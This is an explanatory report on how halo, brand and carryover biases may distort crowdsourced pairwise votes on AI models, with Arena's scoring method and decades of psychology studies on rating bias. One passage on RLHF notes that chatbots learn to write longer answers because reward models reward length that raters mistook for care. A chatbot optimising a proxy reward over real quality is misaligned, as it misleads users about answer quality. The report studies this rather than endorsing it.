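# Halo and carryover effects in crowdsourced pairwise comparisons of AI models

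## How crowdsourced comparisons work and what halo and carryover mean

In crowdsourced pairwise comparison, many people evaluate AI models by reading two answers to the same prompt and choosing the better one or calling a tie. These raters may be volunteers on a public website or paid workers. Researchers often call each comparison a battle. Website operators turn the votes into public leaderboards, and AI developers use votes of the same kind to train chatbots.

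Both uses assume that a vote reflects the quality of the two answers in front of the rater. Two familiar faults of human judgment could make this assumption wrong. A halo effect occurs when an impression of one quality influences the judgment of another, as when a tidy page makes its contents seem more accurate. A carryover effect occurs when an earlier item or judgment influences a later judgment by the same person.

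The largest public voting site is Arena. It began in 2023 as a student project at UC Berkeley called Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. In June 2026 its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million visitors a month in *$100M in eight months*. Those totals cover images, video, code and search as well as text. The text ranking alone had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models as of 22 November (Arena, 2026).

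A lot of money and engineering now depends on these votes. Arena sells evaluations to AI companies, and its annualised revenue has passed $100 million. It tests unreleased models under codenames and, according to its *How It Works* page, shares some of the voters' feedback with the developers. In 2026 it also used more than 5 million votes to build a router, which sends each prompt to the model most likely to handle it well, and trained image generators on 5 million votes.

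### One vote from prompt to reveal

A battle starts when a user types a prompt on any subject. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The user can vote immediately or keep chatting with the same pair until one seems better. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface where users can vote for either answer or choose "tie" or "both are bad". After the vote, the site reveals both names. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), if the user then continues, the next prompt goes to two new models.

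A blind vote is one cast before the models' names appear. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only blind votes count towards the rankings, so votes from the mode in which users pick two models by name are left out. The French government runs a similar site for French speakers, with unpaid users who need no account. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), which describes the French site after it had gathered 250,000 votes, gives reducing brand and expectation biases as a reason for blind comparison.

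Blinding fails when an answer reveals which model wrote it. The founders of Chatbot Arena therefore discarded conversations that contained words such as "Claude" or "OpenAI". Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that since July 2025 a language model has also flagged prompts that try to extract a model's identity, such as "What is your name?". Arena drops those conversations, which make up less than 4% of votes. Neither filter can catch a rater who recognises a model by its writing style, and regular users could get better at this because Arena reveals the models' identities after every vote.

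Chiang and colleagues asked users only to compare answers, and didn't define "better", because they thought it too hard to hold a large crowd to one grading scheme. Each user decides how much weight to give to correctness, completeness, tone or ease of reading. In a demonstration of the site by Chiang and colleagues, one answer misinterprets the question while the other is "Correct, well organized", and the user picks the second. The vote doesn't show how much correctness and organization each contributed to that choice.

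Raters on Arena also write their own prompts, which helps because a person who asks a question usually knows what would answer it. But prompts almost never recur from one pair of models to another, according to the description of a public Arena dataset in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*. In text battles, only the person who wrote the prompt votes, so no one else judges the same two answers. The voting records can therefore show that a user preferred the longer answer, but not whether others reading the same pair would have disagreed.

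### How paid collection differs

AI developers also pay for votes to use in training. Typically the developer or a contractor recruits a limited pool of raters, gives them written instructions on what makes an answer good, and sends them comparisons in batches. The raters often judge answers to prompts that someone else wrote.

Paid raters typically judge far more conversations each than visitors to a public site do. Chiang and colleagues compare their Chatbot Arena data with Anthropic HH, an early public collection of judgments by paid workers. Anthropic HH holds 338,704 conversations from 143 people, or about 2,400 each. Chatbot Arena in January 2024 had 243,329 conversations from 90,051 people, fewer than three each. With so few paid raters, one person's habits can noticeably affect the data, and thousands of judgments per person leave much more room for carryover. Instructions may counteract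 these effects, because a developer can require paid raters to check facts or to score accuracy and clarity separately. A site that relies on volunteers can hardly require this. Findings from one setting therefore may not hold in the other.

### From votes to scores

Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. If β_A and β_B are the strengths of models A and B, then

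P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any difference in strength into a probability between 0 and 1, with equal strengths giving 50%. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. This is an ordinary logistic regression with one coefficient for each AI model.

Arena then stretches the strengths to a scale that resembles chess ratings:

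Arena score = (400 / ln 10) × β + a constant.

On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For a lead of 100 points, the difference in β is 100 × ln 10 / 400, or about 0.576, and σ(0.576) is about 0.64, so the stronger model should win about 64% of the time. Arena calls the conversion purely cosmetic, since it changes no prediction. The constant added to the scores is also arbitrary, because only differences between scores affect predictions.

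The differences at the top of the table are small. On 22 November 2026, the leading text model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points and the runner-up, Gemini 4 Argon, had 1,520. Under the formula, a 7-point lead gives a 51% chance of winning. The leader had about a 55% chance against the fifteenth model, which had 1,493 points. Among models this close, a bias could matter even if it swayed few raters.

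The site previously used Elo ratings, the chess system in which each game moves the players' ratings up or down and recent games count more. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post from the research group that then ran the site, explains the change. Most AI models, unlike chess players, stay the same from one game to the next, so the group preferred a method that weights all games equally and gives steadier ratings. The group counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. The new method assumes that the order of the games does not matter.

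### What the formula assumes about raters

To fit the strengths, the regression multiplies together the probabilities of all the individual votes. In the basic formula, each probability depends only on the two models in the battle, not on the rater, the rater's previous vote, or what the rater believed about the models. A leaderboard therefore measures answer quality only if, given the two answers, each vote is independent of the same rater's other votes and of the models' names.

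Suppose raters who recognise model A's answers give it a fixed bonus b because of its name. Its chance of beating model B is then σ(β_A + b − β_B). The regression cannot separate b from β_A, so it estimates A's strength as their sum, and the fit would still look good. A model that habitually writes in a style raters overvalue would gain in the same way.

Carryover affects win rates differently. Arena does not choose the next pair based on the last vote, so a leftover impression will sometimes help a given model and sometimes hurt it. Over many battles, this mostly pulls win rates towards 50% and makes the models look closer in quality than they are. Carryover gives one model an advantage over another only if what the user saw earlier is systematically related to the current answers, as can happen when a user continues the same conversation after a vote.

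Collecting more votes does not fix either problem. Arena publishes a confidence interval with each score and the range of ranks that the intervals allow. The intervals shrink as votes accumulate, but they measure chance variation, and a bias that most raters share stays in the score however many of them vote. When one person's votes resemble each other, they carry less information than the same number of votes from different people, and an interval that treats them as independent is too narrow.

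An analyst who knows that a factor biases raters' votes can add a term for it to the regression. Arena does this for style, using measures of length and formatting. In 2026, it found that raters favoured the answer on the left in battles it had begun to insert into ordinary one-model chats. Because a preference for the left has no bearing on quality, Arena added a term for position too. This method works only for factors that Arena has recorded, such as position. Arena does not know which company a rater had in mind, so it cannot add a term for that.

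### How votes train a chatbot

Developers use preference votes to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that Lambert (2026) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then use the votes to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. A common version uses the same equation as the leaderboard, P(answer A beats answer B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where r is an answer's score, and training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the raters' choices. In the last step, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model scores answers from the text alone, so if raters chose longer answers because length looked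 like care, length will raise the score and the chatbot will learn to write longer answers. Lambert describes the reward as at best a proxy for the real goal and lists length bias among the method's known difficulties.

### Three suspected sources of bias

A brand effect is a change in judgment that comes from knowing, or believing, which model or company wrote an answer. A rater who admires a company may read a doubtful claim charitably, while one who dislikes it may look for mistakes. This is a halo effect that comes from outside the text. Blind voting hides the name, but raters can still guess which model wrote an answer, and a wrong guess can sway a vote as easily as a right one.

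Style means an answer's length, formatting, emojis and tone, as distinct from what it says and whether it is right. Blinding does not prevent style from influencing raters, because they still see it. Headings and an assured tone could persuade a rater that an answer was written carefully, and the rater may then not check it. The risk should be greatest for questions that raters cannot easily verify, since a rater who already knows the answer has less need of such clues.

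Carryover is the effect of one judgment on the next. It can be assimilation, where the later judgment moves towards the earlier one, or contrast, where it moves away. For example, after a user reads an outstanding answer, the next one seems better than it otherwise would under assimilation and worse under contrast.

Choosing between two answers gives some protection against carryover that rating one answer at a time does not. If an outstanding earlier answer makes both current answers look equally weak, the user may be more likely to press "both are bad", but the order of the two stays the same. The earlier experience can turn a vote for A into a vote for B only if it affects the two answers unequally. For example, a user might choose the left-hand side again, or judge an answer more leniently because it resembles the last winner. A company's name can also affect a later vote if the user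 learns from the reveal which company won and then thinks they recognise its style in the next battle.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 70% of votes in a release of 2025 data were the first in their session. The remaining votes, roughly 30%, followed at least one earlier vote in the same conversation.

### Bias and legitimate taste

Preferring a reply for its good style is not in itself a mistake. Lambert gives the example of two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One curtly tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, and the other offers similar advice with some sympathy. It is reasonable to prefer the second, just as it is reasonable to want clear headings or to find them tiresome. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which measures the influence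 of style on votes. They write that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it".

Layout produces a halo effect when it changes how accurate a user thinks an answer is. Suppose a question about tax gets two answers, one plain and correct, the other well laid out and wrong. One user spots the error but votes for the neat answer anyway because it is easier to use. Another votes for the neat answer because it looks like the work of someone who knows the subject, so they believe it is correct. The first vote reflects the user's own priorities and only the second results from a halo effect, but the site stores the same vote for both.

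A link between formatting and winning therefore does not prove a halo effect by itself. Even if an experiment shows people the same content in two layouts and they prefer one, they may just like how it looks. The evidence is stronger if the layout also changes separate accuracy ratings, or if raters miss more errors in the attractive version. Length needs extra care because a longer answer often contains more information and may deserve to win.

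A model's name should not influence votes on a leaderboard, even though someone who has to act on an answer they cannot check may sensibly put more trust in a model with a good record. The leaderboard is supposed to supply that record. If reputation affects the votes, the ranking partly reflects what people already believed, and a new model with equally good answers will score lower than it should.

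Earlier comparisons can also reasonably influence later ones. A user who has just seen a thorough answer has learned what a model can do and may rightly expect more of the next one. A verdict is harder to defend if the user would have preferred the other of the same two answers had an unrelated battle come first. These distinctions may matter less to a user choosing a chatbot than whether the answers please them, but they matter a great deal to anyone who reads a high score as a sign that a model is right. Since July 2026, Arena has published a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference.

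## Laboratory and field studies of halo and sequence effects in human judgment

Psychologists were trying to separate halo effects from sound judgment long before people began comparing chatbots. Their early evidence came from officers' ratings of soldiers and had the same weakness as today's voting records.

### Officers' ratings and the problem of true halo

In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike examined army ratings in which officers scored each man on several separate qualities. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early handbook, reports that in one officer's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence had a correlation of 0.58 with leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character. A correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that the two rise together perfectly. For three other raters, physique had average correlations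 of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. According to the encyclopedia article *Halo effect*, Thorndike called the figures "too high and too even". He saw no reason why intelligence and physique should be so closely related, and concluded that officers formed a general opinion of a man and let it influence every score.

Good qualities sometimes do go together, which weakens this argument. Psychologists call a real link between them true halo, and a link that exists only in the rater's mind illusory halo. Thorndike had no independent measure of the cadets' intelligence or physique, so he couldn't tell how much of each correlation was real.

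Ratings of two qualities can also correlate when neither judgment influences the other. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, imagine a football player and a drama student rating other men. The football player likes hearty men and admires muscular builds, while the drama student likes witty men and admires lean builds. If hearty men tend to be muscular and witty men lean, each rater will give the same men high scores for both likability and looks, without either score affecting the other. Specialists in job appraisal eventually became so doubtful about such correlations that some proposed a moratorium on using them as outcome measures in applied research.

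The same caution applies to AI answers. A model that reasons well may also organise its answers well. If paid raters score accuracy and clarity separately and the two scores rise together, the correlation could be entirely true halo.

### The warm and the cold lecturer

Nisbett and Wilson avoided the problem with an experiment. They first distinguished a weak halo effect from a strong one. In the weak version, people fill in what they can't see, as when they guess that an attractive stranger in a photograph is kind. In the strong version, a general impression changes their judgment of something they can examine for themselves. The strong version is the relevant one for Arena, where voters can see both answers.

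Each of 118 students at the University of Michigan watched one of two seven-minute filmed interviews with the same lecturer, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked accent. In one he was friendly and welcomed discussion. In the other he was cold, and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. On an eight-point scale, students' liking for him averaged 5.48 after the friendly interview and 3.18 after the cold one.

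The students then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found the same man's appearance irritating. Ratings of his mannerisms split similarly. About half of the warm group liked his accent, while the great majority of the cold group found it irritating. If warmth made no difference, gaps this large would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 experiments.

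The lecturer may have smiled more when he was playing the friendly part, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to another 34 students. These students gave his appearance and mannerisms almost the same ratings in both films. This answers the objection for those two qualities, but not for his accent, which the students couldn't hear.

The raters did not notice the influence. Most of the 34 students who answered a question about it said their liking for the lecturer had not affected their other ratings. Another 56 answered the reverse question, whether his looks, manner and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version thought all three had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson concede that these students could be partly right if the man's accent and looks really were unattractive, but then the warm group was wrong to think them neutral.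 Either way, raters' own reports are a poor guide to whether a company's name or a neat layout swayed them.

A later study of first impressions, *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, supports the main result using a description of the lecturer instead of acting. Students who believed he was warm rated him as a more effective teacher, and as more sociable and less irritable, than students who believed he was cold. The researchers also introduced him to half the students as a professor of physical education and to the other half as a professor of social psychology, which made no difference. Because only some labels change judgments, the effect of a company's name has to be tested separately.

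A 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall, described by Nisbett and Wilson, may be the most relevant of these older studies to judgments of AI answers. Male students gave an essay much higher marks when they thought its writer was an attractive woman rather than an unattractive one, even though they had the whole text and could judge it on its merits. The difference was especially large when the essay was relatively poor.

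### Beer and cola with and without labels

The effect of a brand name is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can remove the label without changing the product. In 1964 Allison and Uhl had people drink five well-known beers at home, with and without labels, and rate each one overall and on characteristics such as strength and bitterness. Drinkers in general did not appear to tell the brands apart without labels, but their ratings changed when the bottles were labeled. Allison and Uhl concluded that the differences people perceived came mainly from marketing.

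Uhl later helped to weaken that conclusion. In *Allison and Uhl Revisited*, Uhl and Mauser (1979) point out that rating beers one at a time is a crude way to test whether people can distinguish them. They therefore gave 240 students pairs of beers to taste, three pairs with labels and three without. For each pair, the students said which beer they preferred and which had more of each of eight taste qualities, with no ties allowed. The students didn't know that the same nine brands were in both sets.

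The labels changed four of the eight taste judgments: strength, lightness, body and how filling the beer was. They had no significant effect on bitterness, aftertaste, carbonation or smoothness. The brands had reputations for the affected qualities, since Canadians commonly thought of American beers as light. Olympia, an American brand, seemed heavier to the students when they couldn't see its name.

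Preferences, the measure most similar to a vote on Arena, did not change significantly between labelled and unlabelled tastings, but Uhl and Mauser describe the result as "quite close" to significance. Labels also affected the preferences of frequent and occasional drinkers differently. When the researchers mapped how closely their measures agreed, labelled and unlabelled preferences were far apart, unlike labelled and unlabelled ratings of most taste qualities. The data are about as consistent with a modest brand effect on choices as with no effect.

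*Probably not the best lager in the world* reports a later experiment that gave young consumers a financial incentive to value three lagers honestly, first blind and then with the bottles in view. They could not pick out their favourite brand blind, and seeing the brands changed their evaluations.

In the best-known study of this kind, McClure, Montague and colleagues (2004) gave 67 people Coke and Pepsi and scanned their brains as they drank. When people didn't know which drink they had, they split evenly between the two, according to *Neuro-Cola* (2008), Stanford Law School's summary of a talk by McClure. Both drinks also produced similar activity in a brain region associated with reward, according to Scientific American's *Buy This*. Knowing the brand strongly influenced preferences and brain responses for Coke, but not for Pepsi. The study's abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Your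 favorite taste or your favorite brand* (2005), describes the two colas as nearly identical in chemical composition. A name can influence choices most when the options are this similar, so a company's name should sway more votes between two answers of nearly equal quality than between a good answer and a bad one.

### When judgments move towards the last one and when they move away

In carryover, the misleading impression comes from the item judged just before, whereas in the halo studies it came from the item itself or its label. *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison* (Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner, 2006) found assimilation in gymnastics scores from the 2004 Olympics, meaning that a gymnast tended to score higher after a rival who had scored well. In experiments that varied the athletes' apparent nationalities, participants' scores for the second gymnast moved toward the first's when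 the two seemed to come from the same country, and away from it when they seemed to come from different countries.

Mussweiler's *'Everything is relative'* explains why a judge's score for a second performance can move toward the first or away from it. A judge who thinks the two performances are alike looks for and finds more similarities, which brings the second score closer to the first, while a judge who thinks they are different looks for differences, and the scores move apart.

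Other theories hold that context changes the standard of comparison. Bless and Schwarz (2010) distinguish these from theories in which context changes the judge's impression of the target itself. If a brilliant answer raises a reader's standard, the next answer will seem worse, so theories about standards explain contrast well. They are less able to explain why an ordinary answer would ever gain from following a brilliant one.

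Haar (2004), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, tested Mussweiler's account with exam marking. Participants played a teacher who graded two students in turn, the first either good or bad. Beforehand, a seemingly unrelated task had primed them to look for either similarities or differences. Those looking for similarities were more likely to mark the second student like the first (assimilation), while those looking for differences were more likely to do the opposite (contrast). Across three experiments, assimilation was stronger than contrast. In later experiments, participants chose questions for a simulated student and asked harder ones when they expected a strong performance. This bias shrank as the student answered more questions. An expectation carried over from one AI answer might similarly fade if the person reads the next answer to the end.

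Results from sports events other than the 2004 Olympics are mixed. Rotthoff found no such effect at the 2009 world gymnastics championships. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, analysed 3,872 scores from the 2012 and 2016 Games. When he pooled all the rounds, each score resembled the one before it. This need not indicate assimilation, because divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and score lower, which would make neighbouring scores similar even with perfectly fair judges. Within rounds, the correlation between a judge's successive scores was negative in six of the eight events, from −0.19 to −0.36, and about zero in the other two.

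This is weaker evidence of contrast than Kramer claims. Each round has only eight dives, and in a random order of eight fixed scores the average correlation between neighbours is −1/7, or about −0.14, because removing a high score lowers the average of the rest. The pairs also dived in the same order in every round. If strong pairs happened to follow weak ones, all eleven judges would produce negative correlations in round after round without any bias. Kramer had predicted assimilation, and only afterwards suggested that synchronised diving makes judges look for differences. Testing a theory that can explain either result after the fact requires an independent measure of how similar the performances seemed.

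Essay marking is the classic task closest to judging AI answers, and here too the direction of the effect varies. In an early experiment, students gave mediocre essays higher marks after poor essays than after good ones, a contrast effect. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* notes that the raters in most such experiments were inexperienced and marked few essays. It reports assimilation in ratings of the kind used in large examinations. The raters' experience and the number of essays they mark may therefore matter, as well as similarity. Time may also matter, since Kramer cites research on essays in which assimilation weakened as the time between ratings grew.

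### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

Scores on a scale can drift up or down without changing who wins. Yes-or-no decisions are a harder test, because a bias has to reverse the outcome. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied three groups of experienced professionals with the same regression:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + controls

Yₜ is 1 if the current decision is favourable and 0 if it is not, and Yₜ₋₁ is the decision before it. If cases arrive in no particular order and only their merits count, β₁ should be zero. A negative β₁ means that a judge who has just said yes is less likely to say yes again. This effect reverses a share of decisions equal to −2β₁a(1 − a), where a is the overall rate of favourable decisions. For a judge who approves half of all cases, this share is half the size of β₁.

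The first group was 357 American immigration judges, who made 150,357 asylum decisions between 1985 and 2013. Courts assign cases to judges at random, and judges take them in order of arrival. Overall, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a refusal. The gap grew to 3.3 points when the researchers left out judges who granted or refused almost everything and compared only cases of the same legal type heard on the same day. A gap of that size means that the order of cases reversed about 1.6% of decisions. Judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum after two grants in a row than after two refusals, against an average grant rate of 29%.

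The second group was bank staff in India, who reviewed old loan applications in sets of six. Under a pay scheme that did not reward accuracy, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the one before. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the gap was 23 points, enough to reverse 9% of decisions. When pay depended on accuracy, the effect among all officers was too small to distinguish from zero. One flaw in the experiment was that most sets contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so a good loan made the next one slightly less likely to be good. Chen and colleagues doubt that the officers exploited this pattern, because the experimenters had told them the order was random and the effect was weakest when exploiting the pattern would have earned them most.

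The third group, baseball umpires, provided the clearest proof of error, because a tracking system records where each pitch went. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire must call a strike if the ball passed through an officially defined zone. In about 1.5 million calls, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call had been a strike, with the location of the pitch held equal. The effect was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the zone than for obvious ones.

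Chen and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes makes the opposite outcome more likely next. Someone who has just approved two loans expects the third to be bad before opening the file. Contrast would produce the same decisions, because a loan looks worse after a good one. But if contrast were the cause, the quality of the last case should affect the current decision. In the asylum and loan data it did not, after the researchers controlled for whether the last decision was yes or no. They could not rule out contrast, because they measured case quality imperfectly.

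Asylum judges swung away from their last decision about three times as strongly when both applicants came from the same country. This fits poorly with Mussweiler's account, in which similarity should bring judgments together. The gambler's fallacy explains it better, since a case that resembles the last one is more likely to feel like part of a run.

### Liking what one has chosen

Making a choice may also change a person's preferences. In the 1950s the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate several items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rose and the rejected item's rating fell. Many psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own preferences, which people relieve by changing those preferences.

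In 2010 Chen and Risen showed that this design can produce the same result even when nobody changes their mind. They assumed only that ratings are unbiased but contain some random error, and that choices partly reflect what people like. Suppose someone gives two albums 7 out of 10 but actually likes the second slightly more. They will probably choose the second, which reveals a preference that the first ratings did not show. When they rate the albums again, the random errors will differ, and the second is more likely to come out ahead.

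Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated participants with fixed preferences for 80 items and added random error to each rating and choice. Over 10,000 repetitions, chosen items rose above rejected ones in the second rating, although no preference had changed. Choices between a liked and a disliked item produced hardly any gap. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, because an easy choice causes little discomfort, so the usual comparison of hard with easy choices can't distinguish dissonance from random error.

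Defenders of the older work replied that the artefact shrinks as choices become more random. The simulation confirms this, but it doesn't show how random real choices are. Chen and Risen proposed a better solution, which is to add a control group that completes both ratings before choosing. The choice can't have influenced this group's ratings, so any gap between them must be an artefact. An effect counts as real only if the gap is larger among people who choose after the first rating and before the second.

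Sharot and colleagues led participants to believe they were choosing between two options when they were not, so the outcome could not reveal their preferences. Participants still came to like an option more after being led to think they had chosen it. *When Flexibility Is Stable* cites this as one of two studies that found the effect with manipulated choices, and notes that Risen and Chen accept the method as valid. So choosing probably does increase liking, but we can't tell from the old experiments by how much. Izuma and Murayama also find some of the newer evidence unconvincing, and want researchers to re-establish the earlier findings with better designs.

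Voting records are ambiguous in the same way. If a user votes for one company's model today and again tomorrow, the first vote may have made them like it more, or they may have preferred its answers all along.

### From these tasks to two AI answers

Most of these judges scored or decided on one thing at a time, so they lacked the protection against carryover that comparing two answers gives. In Uhl and Mauser's tasting, people compared beers in pairs, and the labels changed what they said about the beers more clearly than which one they preferred. The halo in votes may therefore be smaller than the halo in separate ratings of accuracy.

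The gambler's fallacy also requires a category that recurs. Asylum judges always choose between granting and refusing, but each battle usually brings a new prompt and two new models. The obvious constant is the position of the answers. A rater who has picked the left-hand answer four times in a row might feel that the right is due, which could reverse a vote without favouring any particular model.

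People in the brand experiments knew what they were drinking, so the results apply less directly to blind votes than to settings where users see which model is answering.

Carryover may be weaker on Arena because voters can reread an answer, while an umpire sees a pitch only once. Voters also pause between judgments to write a new prompt and wait for the replies, and in the asylum data the effect was about twice as large for cases on the same day as for cases on consecutive days. Other conditions could strengthen carryover. Arena's volunteers get no reward for accuracy, and the loan officers without such a reward were the most affected by their previous decision. Many votes also compare two answers of similar quality, which makes them more like pitches at the edge of the strike zone than obvious ones.

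Chen and colleagues could count umpires' mistakes because a camera recorded whether each pitch was in the official strike zone. Arena voters have no comparable standard when they judge a poem or a message meant to comfort a friend. To test for carryover, researchers therefore have to compare votes on the same two answers after different earlier battles, which Arena's public data rarely allow.

The number of judgments each person makes also differs. Immigration judges hear many hundreds of cases, whereas most votes on Arena are the first in their session. Paid annotators who work through long batches are much more like the judges and loan officers in this respect.

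## Experiments that show, hide or change the name of the source

In the beer and cola studies, researchers measured the effect of a brand by removing the label without changing the drink. With text, they can also put the wrong name on it. If researchers randomly assign which of two names each person sees on the same text, and people judge it differently under the two names, then the names caused the difference.

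### True, false and missing labels

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, each participant read a real patient's question from an online forum and one reply, written by either a physician or a chatbot. The researchers told participants, truthfully or not, that a physician or a chatbot had written it. Because the study included all four combinations of actual and stated source, the researchers could measure the effect of the label separately from the effect of the text.

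Many studies use only true source labels, showing them to some raters and hiding them from the rest. This comparison is fair, but if an AI answer loses support when raters know its source, there are two possible explanations. Raters may dislike anything an AI writes, or the label may have prompted them to look for typical AI errors and find some, in which case it improved their judgment. False labels help separate these explanations. If a human's answer loses just as much support when it is labeled as AI-written, errors peculiar to AI text can't be the reason.

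For a vote between two answers, the Bradley–Terry formula can include the names. Let q be the appeal of an answer's text and n the pull of the name above it:

P(A beats B) = σ((q_A − q_B) + (n_A − n_B)).

Swapping the names reverses the sign of n_A − n_B and changes nothing else. The log-odds of a vote for A are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. These log-odds should differ by twice the effect of the names between true and swapped labels. If the formula is right, the log-odds without any labels should fall midway between the two.

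### "Human" against "AI"

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) ran all three versions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Workers chose the better of two texts of similar length, one human and one AI. The pairs were Wikipedia introductions and AI rewrites of them, human and AI summaries of news articles, and human and AI paragraphs arguing for the same position. The study collected 16,200 judgments. The table gives the share that favoured the AI text.

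| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Summarising | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Persuading | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |

When the labels were swapped between the two texts, preferences shifted with them. Labeling a text as human rather than AI raised its log-odds of winning by 0.67 to 0.81, which roughly doubles the odds. Without labels, the results fell near the midpoint between those for the two labelings, as the formula predicts. On Arena's scale, this effect would equal 115 to 140 points, several times the 34-point gap between the first and fifteenth text models in November 2026.

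The preference of more than 30% that Zhu and colleagues describe is a relative increase. For the rewriting task, the human text's share rose from 48.8% to 64.8% under true labels, or 16 percentage points. The workers had a reason to rely on the labels, since they earned 42 cents for a task that typically took about three minutes. People reading advice they plan to follow may pay more attention to the content.

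The effect was much smaller in Parshakov and colleagues' *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025). They paired human answers to 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as what started the Second World War, with answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama. The 846 participants in the final sample each saw up to five pairs, and a random half were told the source of each answer. Both groups mostly chose the AI answers. Knowing the source raised the log-odds of choosing the human answer by 0.109, which increases the probability by less than 3 percentage points.

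Even that figure is less certain than it looks, because Parshakov and colleagues calculated its margin of error by grouping participants by gender, and this method needs many groups to be reliable. The experiment also had no false labels. Its AI answers were longer on average than the human ones, so participants may have had clearer preferences even without labels, which would have reduced the labels' effect. Many of Zhu's pairs, by contrast, were two versions of the same paragraph. That explanation would fit the cola studies, where the name mattered most between nearly identical drinks, but Parshakov's and Zhu's experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

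Labels can also reverse a preference. In *AI aversion?* (Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad, 2026), 440 Norwegians aged 17 to 21 judged answers to two questions from an online advice service. Each question had one answer from ChatGPT and one from a health professional. Participants who didn't know who wrote each answer rated ChatGPT higher on all four measures: validation (feeling understood), relevance, clarity and usefulness. Those who knew preferred the professionals' answers, although only the ratings for validation were significantly higher.

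The participants' comments suggest this was because those who knew that ChatGPT had written an answer read it more critically and found the professionals' answers more credible and better tailored to the person asking. Because the study didn't use false labels, it can't show whether the faults they found were real or imagined. It also used only four answers, so a different set might have produced a different result.

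Two experiments that misled participants suggest that knowing the source can lower people's ratings even without real faults. In Osborne and Bailey's *Me vs. the machine?* (2025), participants looked favourably on advice from ChatGPT when they believed another participant had written it, but not when they knew its origin. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, 110 people talked to the same counselling chatbot. Those who thought it was human rated its support at 7.12 on average, while those who knew it was an AI gave it 6.34, a gap of about half a standard deviation. When the researchers told the first group the truth and asked them to rate the conversation again, their ratings fell, for example from 7.64 to 6.89 on whether it had met their goals. Learning the source can therefore change how people judge something they have already experienced, which is a good reason for Arena to record the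 vote before it reveals the names.

### Trust in people or distrust of machines

These studies measured liking, quality or usefulness, which are partly matters of taste. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label changes how well people spot bad reasoning. They showed 505 Americans comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy. One comment argued that people should stick to the tradition of fearing snakes because it had long saved lives in Nepal. Participants rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5. One group read that a human had written the comments, another that an AI had, and two more that a human and an AI had worked together, with either the human or the AI in the lead. The last group saw no label.

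Fallacious comments scored 3.35 when labelled as written by a human and 3.37 when labelled as written by a human with AI help. They scored 2.53 under the AI label, 2.59 under the label for an AI with human help and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments received similar ratings under every label. This is a halo effect rather than a general preference for human writing, because belief in a human author made people more forgiving of faulty arguments. The result resembles the old essay experiment, in which the supposed writer's looks mattered most when the essay was poor. Participants who saw the two human-led labels finished about three minutes sooner on average, so they may have read less carefully.

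The group without labels gave the fallacies ratings close to those under the AI label, so the gap seems to have arisen because the human label raised trust, while the AI label hardly lowered it. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2023) summarises an earlier experiment that reached a similar conclusion. Raters who knew nothing about the source preferred AI content, and disclosure narrowed that preference mainly because people favoured human work.

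Neither kind of bias has to affect a vote between two AI answers. On Arena, both answers come from AI models, and voters know it. If distrust of AI makes both look worse by the same amount, it cancels out. A name can change the result only if voters expect more from one company than from another.

### Company and model names

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same two AI answers while randomly changing which company's name appears above each. Several studies are similar, but each lacks an essential part of this design.

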